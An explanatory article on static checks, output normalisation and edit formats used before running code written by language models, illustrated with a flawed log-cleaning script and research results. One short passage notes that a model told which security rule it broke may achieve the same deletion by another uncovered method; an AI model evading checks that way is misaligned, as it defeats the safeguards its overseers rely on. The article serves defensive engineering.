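# Static checks and output normalisation before running code written by AI models

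## From a model's reply to a running program

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write computer programs as text, and many products run that text within seconds. An assistant given a spreadsheet and a question may write a short script, run it and report the answer. A coding agent edits files and runs them in a loop, often with nobody reading the code first. Other software usually processes the model's reply before the code runs. Normalisation rewrites the reply into a standard form, for example with uniform indentation. A static check tests the program's text or structure without running it. The check acts as a gate when its result decides whether the code runs, goes into a file or returns to the model.

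Static checking is much older than language models. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) dates its use in optimising compilers to the early 1960s. Applied to model-written code, it has two easily confused purposes, which are to reduce the number of runs that fail and to reduce the number that do damage. A crash on the first line wastes only a little time, but a program can delete everything in a folder without raising an error.

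### One reply, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a script that deletes `.log` files older than thirty days from the `logs` folder. The model replies with a sentence of prose, a line of three backticks followed by "python", the code below, three more backticks, and an offer of further help.

```python
  import os

  def clean(folder):
      cutoff = time.time() - 30 * 86400
      for name in os.listdir(folder):
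            path = os.path.join(folder, name)
            if os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:
              print("deleting", path)
              os.remove(path)

  clean("logs")
```

The system first extracts the code, without checking what it does. It keeps only the text between the backticks, the delimiters that mark where the code begins and ends. This removes the surrounding prose, which would cause a syntax error in Python. Replies with two code blocks or no closing backticks need separate rules, and a bad rule can leave only half a program.

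The next step is normalisation. Every line of the sample starts at least two spaces in from the margin, and the program would not run that way because leading whitespace is part of Python's grammar. A normaliser removes the two spaces that all the lines share. The remaining indentation is uneven, with steps of four, six and two spaces, but Python allows steps of any size as long as each return matches an earlier level. *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of Python's reference manual, describes the procedure. The tokenizer, which cuts source text into words and symbols, keeps a stack of indentation widths that starts with a zero. When a line is deeper than the top of the stack, the tokenizer adds the line's width and produces an INDENT token. A shallower line must match a width already on the stack; the tokenizer then removes every larger number and produces a DEDENT token for each. In the sample,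 the stack grows to 0, 4, 10, 12, and the last line, which is back at the margin, reduces it to the initial zero.

If the `os.remove` line is indented eleven spaces, Python rejects the file because eleven is not on the indentation stack. A normaliser can make the file valid by moving the line to either twelve spaces or ten. At twelve the line belongs to the `if`, so the script deletes old files, but at ten it belongs to the loop, so the script deletes every file in the folder.

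A parser builds a syntax tree, the structured form of the program, from the tokens. `os.remove(path)` becomes a Call node with one branch for the function, an attribute `remove` on the name `os`, and another for the list of arguments, here the single name `path`. Python parses a whole file before running any of it, so a single syntax error prevents the entire file from running. According to the documentation for Python's *ast* module, which builds these trees, code that parses may still fail to compile. For example, `return 42` outside a function produces a valid tree, because the parsing step doesn't check scope, but it cannot compile. To catch such errors, a gate can also compile the code without running it.

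The sample passes both stages, although it uses `time` without importing it. An undeclared variable stops compilation in a language such as C, but in an interpreted language it may appear only as a failure during the run. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) left interpreted languages out of its study of model errors partly for this reason. A linter can catch some of these errors before the run, because it checks the program text for syntax errors, undefined names and similar faults. Pyflakes, a small linter for Python, parses a file without importing it, which is faster and also avoids running the code. Importing a Python module executes its top-level statements, which in the sample include `clean("logs")`.

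Forgotten imports and mistyped variable names are among the main errors the linter catches, so it reports `time`. Divmod, which hosted the project early on, lists names that a program uses but never defines as one of the linter's two main categories. The linter's checks are limited because it examines each file's syntax tree separately and its developers try hard to avoid false alarms. It misses a misspelling such as `os.path.getmtyme` because the file's tree does not contain the contents of `os`. The wording of a report can also make it unclear which repair is needed. *ReCatcher* (2025), which tested code-writing models with the larger linter Pylint, could not separate missing imports from undeclared variables because Pylint gives both the same message. The error for `time` might need either an import line or a variable definition.

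Pattern rules come next, usually in a security scanner, a static tool that reports code patterns associated with vulnerabilities. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes two common designs. Semgrep applies declarative rules that follow the syntax of the source, while CodeQL stores the code in a database and can trace how data moves across functions. A rule against `os.remove` matches the Call node in the sample and flags it, even though the user asked for deletion. The rule does not match `getattr(os, "rem" + "ove")(path)`, which does the same thing. Pattern rules also do not detect business logic flaws, missing authorisation checks or vulnerabilities that depend on behaviour at run time. The sample has a logic flaw of this sort, since it never checks whether a file name ends in `.log` and therefore deletes any old file in the folder, including notes and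 settings.

The last step is to run the code, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. In *LLMs Writing Code?*, a piece for the Cloud Security Alliance, Rempe (2025) recommends no outbound network access by default, read-only access to files, and limits on memory, processor use and running time, for instance thirty seconds. With read-only access, `os.remove` fails and no files are deleted. But this task needs write access to `logs`, and once the user grants it, the sandbox can only confine the loss to that folder.

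With only the two-space shift corrected, the model's sample script crashes at the first line of `clean`, before it deletes anything. Adding `import time` fixes the crash but lets the script delete the wrong files.

### Four kinds of fault

In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) sorted 5,072 bugs from seven models into syntax bugs (the program does not parse or compile), runtime bugs (it fails when run) and functional bugs (it gives wrong answers). Twenty-two human experts refined the labels. Code that works as written but does harm needs a fourth class, which the study does not count because it is based on passing unit tests.

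A parser for the right version of Python can determine exactly whether code contains grammar errors, because they depend only on the text. One example in Dou and colleagues, `from heapq import *` inside a function, is a borderline case: it has a valid syntax tree, and only the compilation step rejects it. They also classify missing imports as syntax errors, which is debatable for Python, where a missing import normally causes an undefined-name error during the run. Syntax errors have almost disappeared in current models. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5, and found no syntax errors among about 25,700 failures.

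Static checks can catch only some run-time failures. Dou and colleagues describe a program that ends with `return result % MOD` but never defines `MOD`, which a linter would catch. Another program calls `sort` on a tuple, a Python sequence that can't be changed and has no such method. A linter that looks only at names misses this error, but a type checker, which works out what kind of value each expression has, can find it if it can establish that the value is a tuple. A third program rotates a list using the remainder after dividing by the list's length, so it crashes when the list is empty. A cautious tool could warn that the length might be zero, but whether the list is ever empty depends on the input.

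In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, where models wrote whole Python classes, 43.84% of failures were attribute errors (the code used an attribute or method the object did not have), 21.65% were type errors, and 1.32% were undefined names. Undefined names accounted for 14.44% of failures on the synthetic exercises but less than 0.3% of failures on code from real projects. These figures suggest that a linter that checks only for undefined names would catch a small share of the failures in realistic work, and that most of the rest depend on what kind of object a variable holds.

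Wrong answers are even harder for static checks to detect. One task in Dou and colleagues requires a function that joins a tuple of positive integers into one number, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes 123. The model's version multiplies a running total by ten and adds the next integer. It returns 123 for (1, 2, 3), but for (1, 20) it returns 30 instead of 120. The code is well formed, so a static check could find the fault only by comparing the code with a statement of what the function should do. In most pipelines, the only such statement is the user's request in ordinary English.

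Functional bugs were also the largest class. On the hardest of the three problem sets, 1.2% of GPT-4's programs had syntax bugs, 7.2% had runtime bugs and 39.3% had functional bugs. Its pass@1, the share of tasks for which its first attempt passed the tests, was 51.5%. Repairing every syntax bug perfectly could have raised that figure by at most 1.2 percentage points. The gain would probably have been smaller, because each program was labelled by its earliest kind of failure, and a program that parses may still crash or return a wrong answer. GPT-4 is an old model and these rates are out of date, but for any model, the gain from syntax repair can't exceed the share of programs with syntax bugs.

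Tests also miss some mistakes. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) used two problem sets with an average of seven and three tests per question, and they note that mistakes can go undetected where tests cover too little. Tests miss almost all harmful behaviour. A script that returns the right number and also deletes a folder counts as solved unless a test inspects the folder.

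Finally, whether a program is harmful depends only partly on its code. The call `os.remove(path)` can be harmless in one folder and do serious damage in another, depending on factors such as who owns the files, whether a backup exists and what the user meant. A static check can report that a program contains a deletion, and sometimes what it is likely to delete, but it cannot determine from the code alone whether the deletion will do harm.

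### Why no static check can decide everything

Better tools would remove some of these limits. Others are mathematical. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, implies that no program can correctly answer, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about how that program behaves. Møller and Schwartzbach demonstrate a special case by way of the halting problem, Turing's proof that no procedure can tell in every case whether a computation will ever stop. Their demonstration concerns a variable that may or may not keep its value. The same construction works for a deleted file:

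```python
simulate(machine)
os.remove(path)
```

Suppose a program's first line runs an arbitrary computation that touches no files, and the program then deletes a file. It reaches the deletion if and only if the computation ends. A checker that could always tell whether a program will delete the file could also tell whether any computation ends, which Turing showed no program can do. Møller and Schwartzbach also show that no analysis can decide whether a program may fail, even if it only has to work for programs that always halt.

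Very short programs can also be hard to check in practice. Whether three whole numbers have cubes that add up to 42 was an open question from 1954 until 2019, when a search that took more than a million hours of computing found three that do. In 2018, no checker could have established whether a script that searches for such numbers and deletes a folder if it finds them would ever delete the folder.

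The theorem applies to questions about a program's behaviour, not its text. A simple search can determine whether the characters `os.remove` occur in a file. A static check in effect replaces a question about behaviour with one about text, and it errs when the two have different answers. Its designer can choose whether it errs towards false alarms or missed faults. A verification tool is sound, in the usual sense, if it never misses a fault of the kind it looks for, though it may raise some false alarms. Pyflakes is designed to keep false alarms rare, so it misses some faults. A gate against harm can be very cautious and refuse every program that uses anything outside an allowlist, a list of permitted imports, calls or operations. Such a gate would also refuse the script that clears out old logs, even if it were well written.

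### Repair, rejection and blocking

When a check finds a fault, the surrounding system can silently repair the code, reject it and tell the model why, or block it.

Silent repair works well when a fault has one sensible correction, such as the two-space shift in the sample. It is fast and needs no further call to the model. It causes problems when a fault has several possible corrections and the tool picks one, as with the line at eleven spaces, because the user then runs a program that neither the model nor any person wrote, usually without knowing it.

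When code is rejected, the model receives a message such as "line 4: undefined name 'time'" and a request for another attempt. The model can use the whole task to choose between corrections that a rule could only guess at. But the second reply takes more time and money, and it must go through the entire pipeline again because it may contain new faults. Nogueira and colleagues measured how often such feedback helped with compilation errors in C, C++, Java and Rust. They counted an error as fixed only if the new program passed all its tests, and as partially fixed if it compiled but failed a test. By this strict measure, feedback fixed 12.4% to 15.4% of errors for six of the ten error types, but only 5.3% of undeclared variables and 7.8% of mismatched types. Their explanation is that a missing import takes a single local edit, whereas an undeclared variable requires reasoning about the rest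 of the code. Most of the models were small open ones, so stronger current models may well do better, but the gap between error types seems more likely to last than the rates themselves.

When a program breaks a security rule, explaining why can also help the model get around the rule. A model told that `os.remove` was the violation may delete the file in its next reply by another method that no rule covers.

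With blocking, the system refuses to run the code and requests nothing further. This makes sense where a bad run would do much more harm than no run at all. Rempe proposes a softer form, in which a person must approve any code that modifies data, calls external services or could destroy something. The log script would need this approval, and a careful reviewer might notice the missing test for `.log`. But a reviewer who has just seen fifty harmless requests in a row may not read carefully enough to catch it.

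### The arithmetic of a gate

How often a gate is right when it stops a program depends on three quantities. The base rate *b* is the share of all programs that are bad. Recall, *r*, is the share of bad programs that the check flags. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of good programs that it flags by mistake. Out of all programs, then, a share *rb* is bad and flagged, and a share *f*(1 − *b*) is good and flagged. Precision, the share of flagged programs that really are bad, follows directly:

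precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A flag is informative only if its precision exceeds the base rate, which means *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) > *b*. Dividing both sides by *b* and rearranging gives *r*(1 − *b*) > *f*(1 − *b*), which holds exactly when *r* is greater than *f*. The check must therefore flag bad programs at a higher rate than good ones, because if the two rates are equal, it does no better than picking programs at random.

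In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 programs are bad, and the check has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the bad programs and 45 of the 900 good ones, so its precision is 80/125, or 64%. Of the 875 programs that pass, 20 are bad, which lowers the share of bad programs from 10% to about 2.3%. If the model improves until only 1% of its programs are bad and the check stays the same, precision falls. Out of 10,000 programs, the check then flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, for a precision of about 14%.

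The frequency of a given error can vary widely between models. In the C++ programs that Nogueira and colleagues examined, Gemini-2.0-Flash left out a needed import 532 times, while the open model GPT-oss:120b did so once. A check that is useful with one model can therefore be mostly a nuisance with another.

The same figures show how a gate affects pass@1. If "bad" means that a program fails its tests, pass@1 starts at 90% in the first case. A gate that simply blocks what it flags stops 80 bad programs, which would have failed anyway, and turns 45 good ones into failures, so the score falls to 85.5%. Blocking can never raise pass@1, but repair or a second attempt can, although a score that includes second attempts is no longer strictly pass@1.

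How well a check performs depends on what counts as bad. A parser, for example, has 100% recall and no false alarms if bad means "does not parse". But its recall is zero if bad means "would do damage when run", because any program that can run and do damage will also parse, and so pass the check.

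## Rule-based repair of indentation, surplus text and missing imports

In *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest early test of normalisation. They collected thousands of failed programs, diagnosed the errors, and wrote rules to fix those that looked mechanical. Their tool, LlmFix, standardises indentation, removes surplus code after the finished function and adds missing imports, all without calling a model again.

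The failures came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with an average of 7.7 tests each. Fourteen models each attempted every exercise ten times, producing 22,960 programs, of which 12,837 failed. For each failure, the researchers recorded the first error that Python raised.

| Python error | Usual meaning | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | wrong answer, or an empty function | 8,171 | 63.64% |
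| NameError | unknown name | 2,916 | 22.71% |
| SyntaxError | broken grammar | 739 | 5.76% |
| ValueError, IndexError, TypeError | unsuitable value, position or type | 848 | 6.61% |
| IndentationError | lines that do not line up | 32 | 0.25% |
| Seven others | | 131 | 1.02% |

Wen and colleagues found 19 causes of these errors. They judged a cause fixable by rule if it looked much the same in every program, stayed within one part of the code and had a simple remedy. Missing imports, inconsistent indentation and functions that broke off at the model's length limit met all three conditions. Unbalanced brackets did not, because the right place for a bracket depends on what the line should compute. Inconsistent names, as when a model defines `is_prime` and then calls `isPrime`, also failed to meet all three.

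### Indentation in two passes

LlmFix first rounds each line's leading spaces to a multiple of four. It leaves multiples of four unchanged, subtracts two from any other even number, so 6 becomes 4, and rounds odd numbers to the nearest multiple, so 5 becomes 4 and 7 becomes 8. It then writes one tab for every four spaces. The published pseudocode has only "a tab", but a single tab for every indented line would flatten all nesting.

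A second pass then goes through the lines from the top, looking for colons, which in Python usually open a block. If a line ends in a colon and the next line has the same number of tabs, the pass adds one tab to the next line.

The script for deleting old logs makes a good test, since the model returned it with uneven steps and a two-space margin. For the function `clean`, the two passes give these results:

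| Line | Spaces in the reply | Tabs after rounding | Tabs after the colon pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def clean(folder):` | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| `cutoff = ...` | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| `for name in os.listdir(folder):` | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| `path = ...` | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| `if os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:` | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| `print("deleting", path)` | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| `os.remove(path)` | 14 | 3 | 3 |

Rounding puts `def` at the margin, where it belongs, and indents the next two lines by one tab. The `path` and `if` lines have twelve spaces, already a multiple of four, so they stay at three tabs. Python allows the jump from one tab to three. But rounding also moves the `print` and `os.remove` lines from fourteen spaces to twelve, level with the `if` that should contain them.

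The colon pass has three lines to examine. The lines after `def` and `for` are already deeper than their headers, so nothing changes there. The line after `if` is not, and the pass moves `print` to four tabs. It then reaches `print`, finds no colon at the end, and leaves `os.remove` where it is:

```python
def clean(folder):
    cutoff = time.time() - 30 * 86400
    for name in os.listdir(folder):
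            path = os.path.join(folder, name)
            if os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:
                print("deleting", path)
            os.remove(path)
```

This parses and compiles. When run, it reports deleting only the old files but deletes every file in the folder. If a normaliser had first removed the shared two-space margin, the line widths would have been 0, 4, 4, 10, 10, 12 and 12, and the same two passes would have produced the correct nesting.

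The colon pass moves only one line, so when rounding brings a body of several lines level with its header, only the first line goes back inside. A parser placed after the normaliser will often accept the result. The code fails to compile only if a stranded line is not allowed where it is, for example a `return` outside its function. That happens readily with code consistently indented by two spaces, which is valid Python, because rounding moves the whole top level of the function body to the margin and the colon pass brings one line back. Wen and colleagues apply LlmFix only to programs that contain an error, so working two-space code is safe, but a two-space program whose only error is a missing import may not be.

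The pass also identifies block headers by a colon at the end of a line, without checking the grammar. After a comment that ends in a colon, it indents the next statement one tab too far, which causes an indentation error. It does not recognise an `if` line as a header when a comment follows the colon.

Instead of rounding, a more careful normaliser could remove the shared margin, try to parse the code, and then replace each level on Python's indentation stack with a uniform step. This leaves the program's structure unchanged, provided the tool does not alter the contents of multi-line strings, where spaces are data. This method does not settle where to put a line that matches no level, but the tool could return that line to the model.

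On HumanEval, a wrong guess about indentation does no harm, because the program had already failed and its functions only compute answers. But a wrong guess in the log script could put files at risk, because the repair makes it possible to run a script that Python could not have run before.

### Cutting off surplus code

Models trained mainly to continue a text often don't stop when a function is complete. They keep writing more functions until they reach the length limit in the middle of a line. The broken last function then prevents the whole file from compiling, including the part the user wanted.

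Earlier tools cut at fixed markers. *SALLM* (2023), a framework for assessing the security of generated code, discards everything from the first new line that begins with `def`, `class`, `if`, `@app` or three quotation marks. *FRANC* (2023), which filters and ranks code suggestions, removes whatever follows the requested function. For incomplete Java code, it deletes lines from the bottom up and adds one or two closing brackets. These rules are fast, but cutting at the next `def` also removes a helper function the model placed below the main one. The Java rule can drop the last statements of a method and leave a shorter method that still compiles.

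Wen and colleagues give examples where simple rules for cutting surplus text fail. In one reply, the helper `is_prime` comes before `prime_fib`, the function that the exercise asks for, so a tool that keeps only the first function discards the answer. In another, a correct `encode_cyclic` is followed by several unrequested cipher functions. Two of these functions have unclosed brackets and the last is incomplete, so removing only the last function still leaves unclosed brackets in the code.

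LlmFix therefore compiles the whole text without running it and, if that fails, removes the last function and compiles again. It repeats this until the code compiles or only one function remains. In the cipher example, this removes the broken functions and keeps `encode_cyclic`.

The loop checks only that the code compiles, so surplus code that compiles stays in the file, and any of it at the top level will run. If the syntax error is in an early helper, the loop deletes every function after it, perhaps including the requested one, without fixing the error. This doesn't change a benchmark score, since the program would have failed anyway, but truncation can do more damage in a script that acts on files. Suppose the script moves some files and then calls a function that writes an index of them. If the loop has removed that function, the script now compiles, moves the files and crashes at the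 call.

### Adding imports

To repair missing imports, LlmFix uses a small database of modules that models often call, mostly from Python's standard library, and the names of the functions and variables in them. When a program stops with an error saying that `hashlib` is not defined, LlmFix finds `hashlib` in the database and adds `import hashlib` at the top of the program.

Wen and colleagues describe LlmFix as static analysis, but its import step depends on an error that appears only when the program runs. This matters little for an arithmetic exercise. However, a script with side effects may have sent an email or moved half the files before it reaches the unknown name, and the repaired version will start again from the beginning. If a linter such as Pyflakes were used to find the unknown name, the missing import could be added before the first run.

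In the log script, only the crash on `time` stops the wrongly indented version from affecting the user's files, and the import step removes that crash.

An undefined name doesn't always determine which import is missing. Python raises the same NameError for a missing `datetime` whether the program needs `import datetime`, which suits a call to `datetime.datetime.now()`, or `from datetime import datetime`, which suits `datetime.now()`. The wrong choice replaces the NameError with an AttributeError. A tool can often tell which import is needed from how the program uses the name, but not from the name alone. A list of real modules also can't repair an import of a package that doesn't exist.

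*Context Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CATGen, a more cautious tool that generates Java unit tests for industrial projects. An early version sent compiler errors back to the model for repair, but similar errors recurred from round to round while the cost rose. CATGen now looks up an unresolved name in the class under test, neighbouring files and the project's libraries, and inserts an import when there is only one match. If several match, it prefers a candidate from the project itself that fits the testing framework. Failing that, another rule removes or rewrites the reference.

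On 183 methods from eight proprietary projects, 91.8% of CATGen's test methods compiled, compared with 51.0% to 67.1% for five other model-based tools. The import rule can explain only part of this lead, because CATGen also gives the model a test class that already contains the main imports, and applies seven other repair rules. Only 54.6% of CATGen's test methods passed when run, though this was more than the 30.2% to 41.7% for the other model-based tools. The rules also make the compilation rate a somewhat generous measure, because a test that compiles after an unresolvable reference is removed may check less than the version the model wrote.

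### How much LlmFix gained

LlmFix repaired 2,191 of the 12,837 failures, or 17.1%. Five older program-repair tools, designed for human-written code, each repaired less than 1%. LDB, a debugger that shows a model how its program behaved step by step and asks for a correction, repaired 15.7%. The paper's headline improvement of 8.9% over LDB is relative; the absolute difference is 1.4 percentage points.

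LlmFix and LDB together repaired 24.9% of the failures. If the combination lost none of the repairs that either made alone, at least 1,005 failures were repairable by either tool alone, which is half of LDB's total. For those failures, a few rules were enough without a model, at an average of 11.5 milliseconds per repair. This is a good reason to run the rules before the debugger, at least where a wrong repair is harmless.

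The 17.1% probably overstates the rules' benefit, however, because Wen and colleagues derived the rules from the same failures they used to measure it. MBPP, a second set of short Python exercises, is a fairer test because they had not used it for the analysis. LlmFix raised average pass@1 by 5.4 percentage points on MBPP, compared with 9.5 on HumanEval (from 44.1% to 53.6%). The "7.5%" in the paper's summary is the mean of these two gains, so it is also in percentage points.

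Removing an error was also much easier than producing a correct program. On HumanEval, LlmFix removed an average of 90.3% of NameErrors and 99.7% of syntax and indentation errors. These errors had accounted for 3,687 failures. Even if all 2,191 successful repairs were to programs with these errors, at least four in ten of the affected programs still failed, most of them after the original error had been removed.

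Wen and colleagues also switched off one step at a time. On HumanEval, average pass@1 fell by 5.9 points without the import step and by 3.4 without truncation. Without the step that contains the indentation passes, it fell by 7.2. (The three losses add up to more than the total gain of 9.5 because some programs needed more than one repair.)

Indentation repair can't account for most of the 7.2 points. Only 32 of the 22,960 programs failed first on indentation, so fixing all of them could have raised pass@1 by about 0.14 points. Other syntax errors may have hidden some bad indentation, but syntax and indentation failures together affected only 3.4% of programs. The most likely source of the difference is the rest of the same step, which also removes `assert` statements, calls that wait for keyboard input, and the block of code that runs only when a file is started directly. Models often append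 their own tests, and a wrong expected value in one of them can make a correct function fail. The experiment removed the whole step at once, so it can't separate these effects.

Stripping `assert` statements is sensible on a benchmark that supplies its own tests, but elsewhere an `assert` may be a safeguard. If the model had written `assert name.endswith(".log")` above the deletion in the log script, the program would have stopped at the first file without that extension. A filter that drops every `assert` would let the program delete that file.

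The gain from each step also varied by benchmark, even for a single model. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the import step added 9.8 points on HumanEval and 1.2 on MBPP, whereas truncation added almost nothing on HumanEval and 7.8 points on MBPP. A developer would have to measure the effect of such rules on their own tasks.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the fourteen models date from 2023. All except GPT-3.5-turbo were open models with at most 34 billion parameters, and the best of them solved 63% of HumanEval unaided. Several were built to continue code and had little training in answering requests, which helps explain the runaway functions.

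Wen and colleagues also tested six somewhat newer open models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3 families, and report an average relative improvement of 12.4%. That is about 6.2 percentage points, slightly less than the earlier 7.5. None of the six models is close to the current frontier, so the results give little idea of how much LlmFix would improve a 2026 model.

The best evidence that indentation errors still affected stronger models comes from program repair. In *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) asked thirteen models to fix real bugs in Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python projects. With a basic prompt containing only the faulty function, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 22.7% of the Java bugs at the first attempt but 7.6% of the Python bugs, and GPT-4o fixed 16.3% and 3.9% respectively. The researchers examined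 the Python patches and traced the weak results largely to indentation errors. The Gemini models made far fewer of these errors, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best Python score, at 12.5%.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why indentation problems are so rare in HumanEval and so troublesome here. A HumanEval function starts at the left margin of its own file. A repaired method often has to go back into a class at its original depth, so if a model returns it starting at the left margin, the code is valid but its indentation doesn't match the class. Campos and colleagues do not identify this as the cause, but similar whitespace mismatches are a familiar problem in file edits.

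They recommend a linting or formatting step for Python, though they did not test one. The choice of tool would matter, because a linter reports a misaligned line without moving it, and many formatters, including Black, must parse a file before they can format it. If a method was returned at the wrong depth, the fix is to shift all its lines by the same amount. This preserves their relative indentation and avoids the risk of LlmFix's rounding.

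Another result from the same study makes the role of indentation less certain. On a broader sample of 100 bugs per language, the researchers added the failing test and its error message to the prompt. The Python score of a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 rose from 6.3% to 40.1%, and Python became the highest-scoring of the four languages for three of the six models. Information about a failing test should not by itself improve a model's indentation, so either the properly laid-out test code in the longer prompt also improved the layout of the replies, or indentation had spoiled fewer patches than the first experiment suggested.

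By 2026, experiments routinely cleaned and parsed model output. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) used ten configurations of recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, to generate 4,000 test suites for 100 Python classes, with four prompts for each class. Their pipeline removes Markdown fences and prose, normalises the formatting and runs Python's parser on the result. If a reply does not parse, the pipeline records a syntax failure.

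Al-Ahmad and colleagues publish no separate count of these syntax failures. They report the share of suites that ran to completion, which ranged from 7% to 84% depending on the model and the prompt. Across all prompts, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning reached 77.8%, while both DeepSeek configurations stayed below 18%. The rate for the benchmark's human-written suites was 82%. To count as complete, a suite had to get through mutation testing, which runs it against many slightly altered copies of the class, so some of the incomplete runs are timeouts. The other typical causes they list are import errors and crashes while the test runner was collecting the tests. They cleaned every reply the same way and had no uncleaned group for comparison, so their results cannot show how many suites the cleaning saved.

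Syntax errors probably explain little of the shortfall, since *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* found none. For Claude, the main cause was an error in the prompt. The template specified which class to import, sometimes with the wrong capitalisation, and Claude copied the line as given. The import then failed, which made the whole suite fail. Python's parser accepts such a line, but a CATGen-style rule could compare the imported name with the classes in the module and correct it whenever exactly one differs only in capitalisation.

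## Strict formats for marking code changes

When a model edits an existing file, the program that receives its reply must find the code, work out which lines it replaces, and detect edits that don't fit the file. A delimiter template makes this possible by putting fixed markers around the code, like the backticks in the log script's reply, and including details that locate the edit, such as a file name and some of the old text. If a marker is missing or the location doesn't exist, the program rejects the edit and usually returns an error message to the model.

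Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes an old file *C* and a new file *C*′ and produces a description of the change. Patch applies that description to the old file, and the two must satisfy

Patch(*C*, Diff(*C*, *C*′)) = *C*′

In an agent, the model replaces the Diff function and makes mistakes that the function would not. The mistakes it can make depend on what the format requires it to copy or count.

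### One change in four formats

Suppose a user has saved the script for deleting old logs as `clean.py`, with its indentation and imports repaired. The user then asks a model to add the missing test for the `.log` extension, which requires changing only line 8.

With a fenced block, the model returns the whole file between two lines of three backticks, and the program overwrites the old version:

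```python
import os
import time

def clean(folder):
    cutoff = time.time() - 30 * 86400
    for name in os.listdir(folder):
        path = os.path.join(folder, name)
        if name.endswith(".log") and os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:
            print("deleting", path)
            os.remove(path)

clean("logs")
```

When the model rewrites the whole passage, the program that applies the change doesn't have to find where it goes, so it can't put it in the wrong place. But to change one line of a twelve-line passage, the model has to write all twelve, and it may alter or drop some of the others as it copies them.

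A search-and-replace block contains only the old text and the new:

```
clean.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
        if os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:
=======
        if name.endswith(".log") and os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

*SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rules for this format. The search text must match the file exactly, including whitespace, and must occur only once. An empty search text means rewriting the entire file, so a model that leaves it empty by accident can replace the whole script with one line. Many agents offer the same operation as a tool called `str_replace`, which takes the old and new text as arguments.

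A patch, here in the common "unified diff" form, adds line numbers and surrounding lines:

```
@@ -5,7 +5,7 @@
     cutoff = time.time() - 30 * 86400
     for name in os.listdir(folder):
         path = os.path.join(folder, name)
-        if os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:
+        if name.endswith(".log") and os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:
             print("deleting", path)
             os.remove(path)
 
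```

The header means the excerpt starts at line 5 and covers seven lines in both versions. A minus sign marks a line to delete, a plus sign marks a line to add, and a space marks an unchanged line shown for context.

Line hashes remove the need to repeat old text. When the model reads the file, every line arrives with its number and a short code computed from its contents, and the model refers to the line by that tag. In the syntax of *hashline edit*, the documentation for one such tool, and with an invented code, the change is:

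```
{
  op: "replace",
  pos: "8#VK",
  lines: "        if name.endswith(\".log\") and os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:"
}
```

Cheng and colleagues measured how hard some of these formats are for a small model. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on each one and averaged its pass@1 over five sets of editing tasks.

| What the model writes | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| The whole file | 57.1% |
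| Changed lines, located by line number | 14.1% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source | 31.1% |
| Patch with line numbers and three lines of context | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source | 37.7% |
| Changed region, located by the shortest unique text | 45.7% |
| The same, with at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Whole functions, located by their text | 57.3% |

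The model often miscounted lines, even when it was given the line numbers. The patching tool also relied only on the line numbers in the patch and skipped the usual check against the context, so a miscounted header put code in the wrong place. A normal tool would probably have refused the change. Formats that locate code by its text did much better, and rewriting complete functions closed the remaining gap. Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to rewrite either whole functions or the whole file, whichever was shorter. This maintained accuracy and cut time and cost by over 30% on long files.

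### How edits go wrong

Fenced blocks break when the code contains a fence. Under CommonMark, the standard specification of Markdown, a block ends at the first line that contains only the opening fence's character, repeated at least as many times. If a model wraps a document in three backticks and includes an example that also uses three, the example's closing fence ends the outer block. Four backticks in the outer fence would prevent this.

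*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 was asked for a four-slide presentation as a Markdown file. The model used three backticks both around the file and around the C examples in it. A program that extracted the first fenced block reported no error but returned only about half the presentation, ending inside an example on the second slide.

On prompts built to provoke such collisions, 38.0% of replies from nine models had acceptable content but faulty boundaries. When Lee and Kang ran 248 real requests from public chat logs on sixteen models, only 1.97% of the replies had faulty boundaries. The rate was 17.5% when the model had wrapped its reply in an outer fence and 0.77% when it had not. Lee and Kang chose requests likely to need code blocks, so the overall rate in ordinary traffic is probably lower still.

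The damage a truncated program can do depends on the language. If a Python script contains a fenced example inside a multi-line string, cutting the script there leaves the string open, causing a syntax error that prevents any of it from running. A shell executes commands as it reads them, so the commands before the cut may run.

Search-and-replace blocks fail when the model's copy of the old text differs from the file. Sweep, which develops a coding agent for JetBrains editors, reports in *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* that about 13% of the agent's `str_replace` calls failed, compared with under 1% of calls to read or search files. In 77% of the failures, the tool could not find the old text. One cause was that Claude often put spaces on blank lines, and the editor deleted those spaces on saving. Claude could not see this change, so when it later quoted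 its own code, the quotation no longer matched the file.

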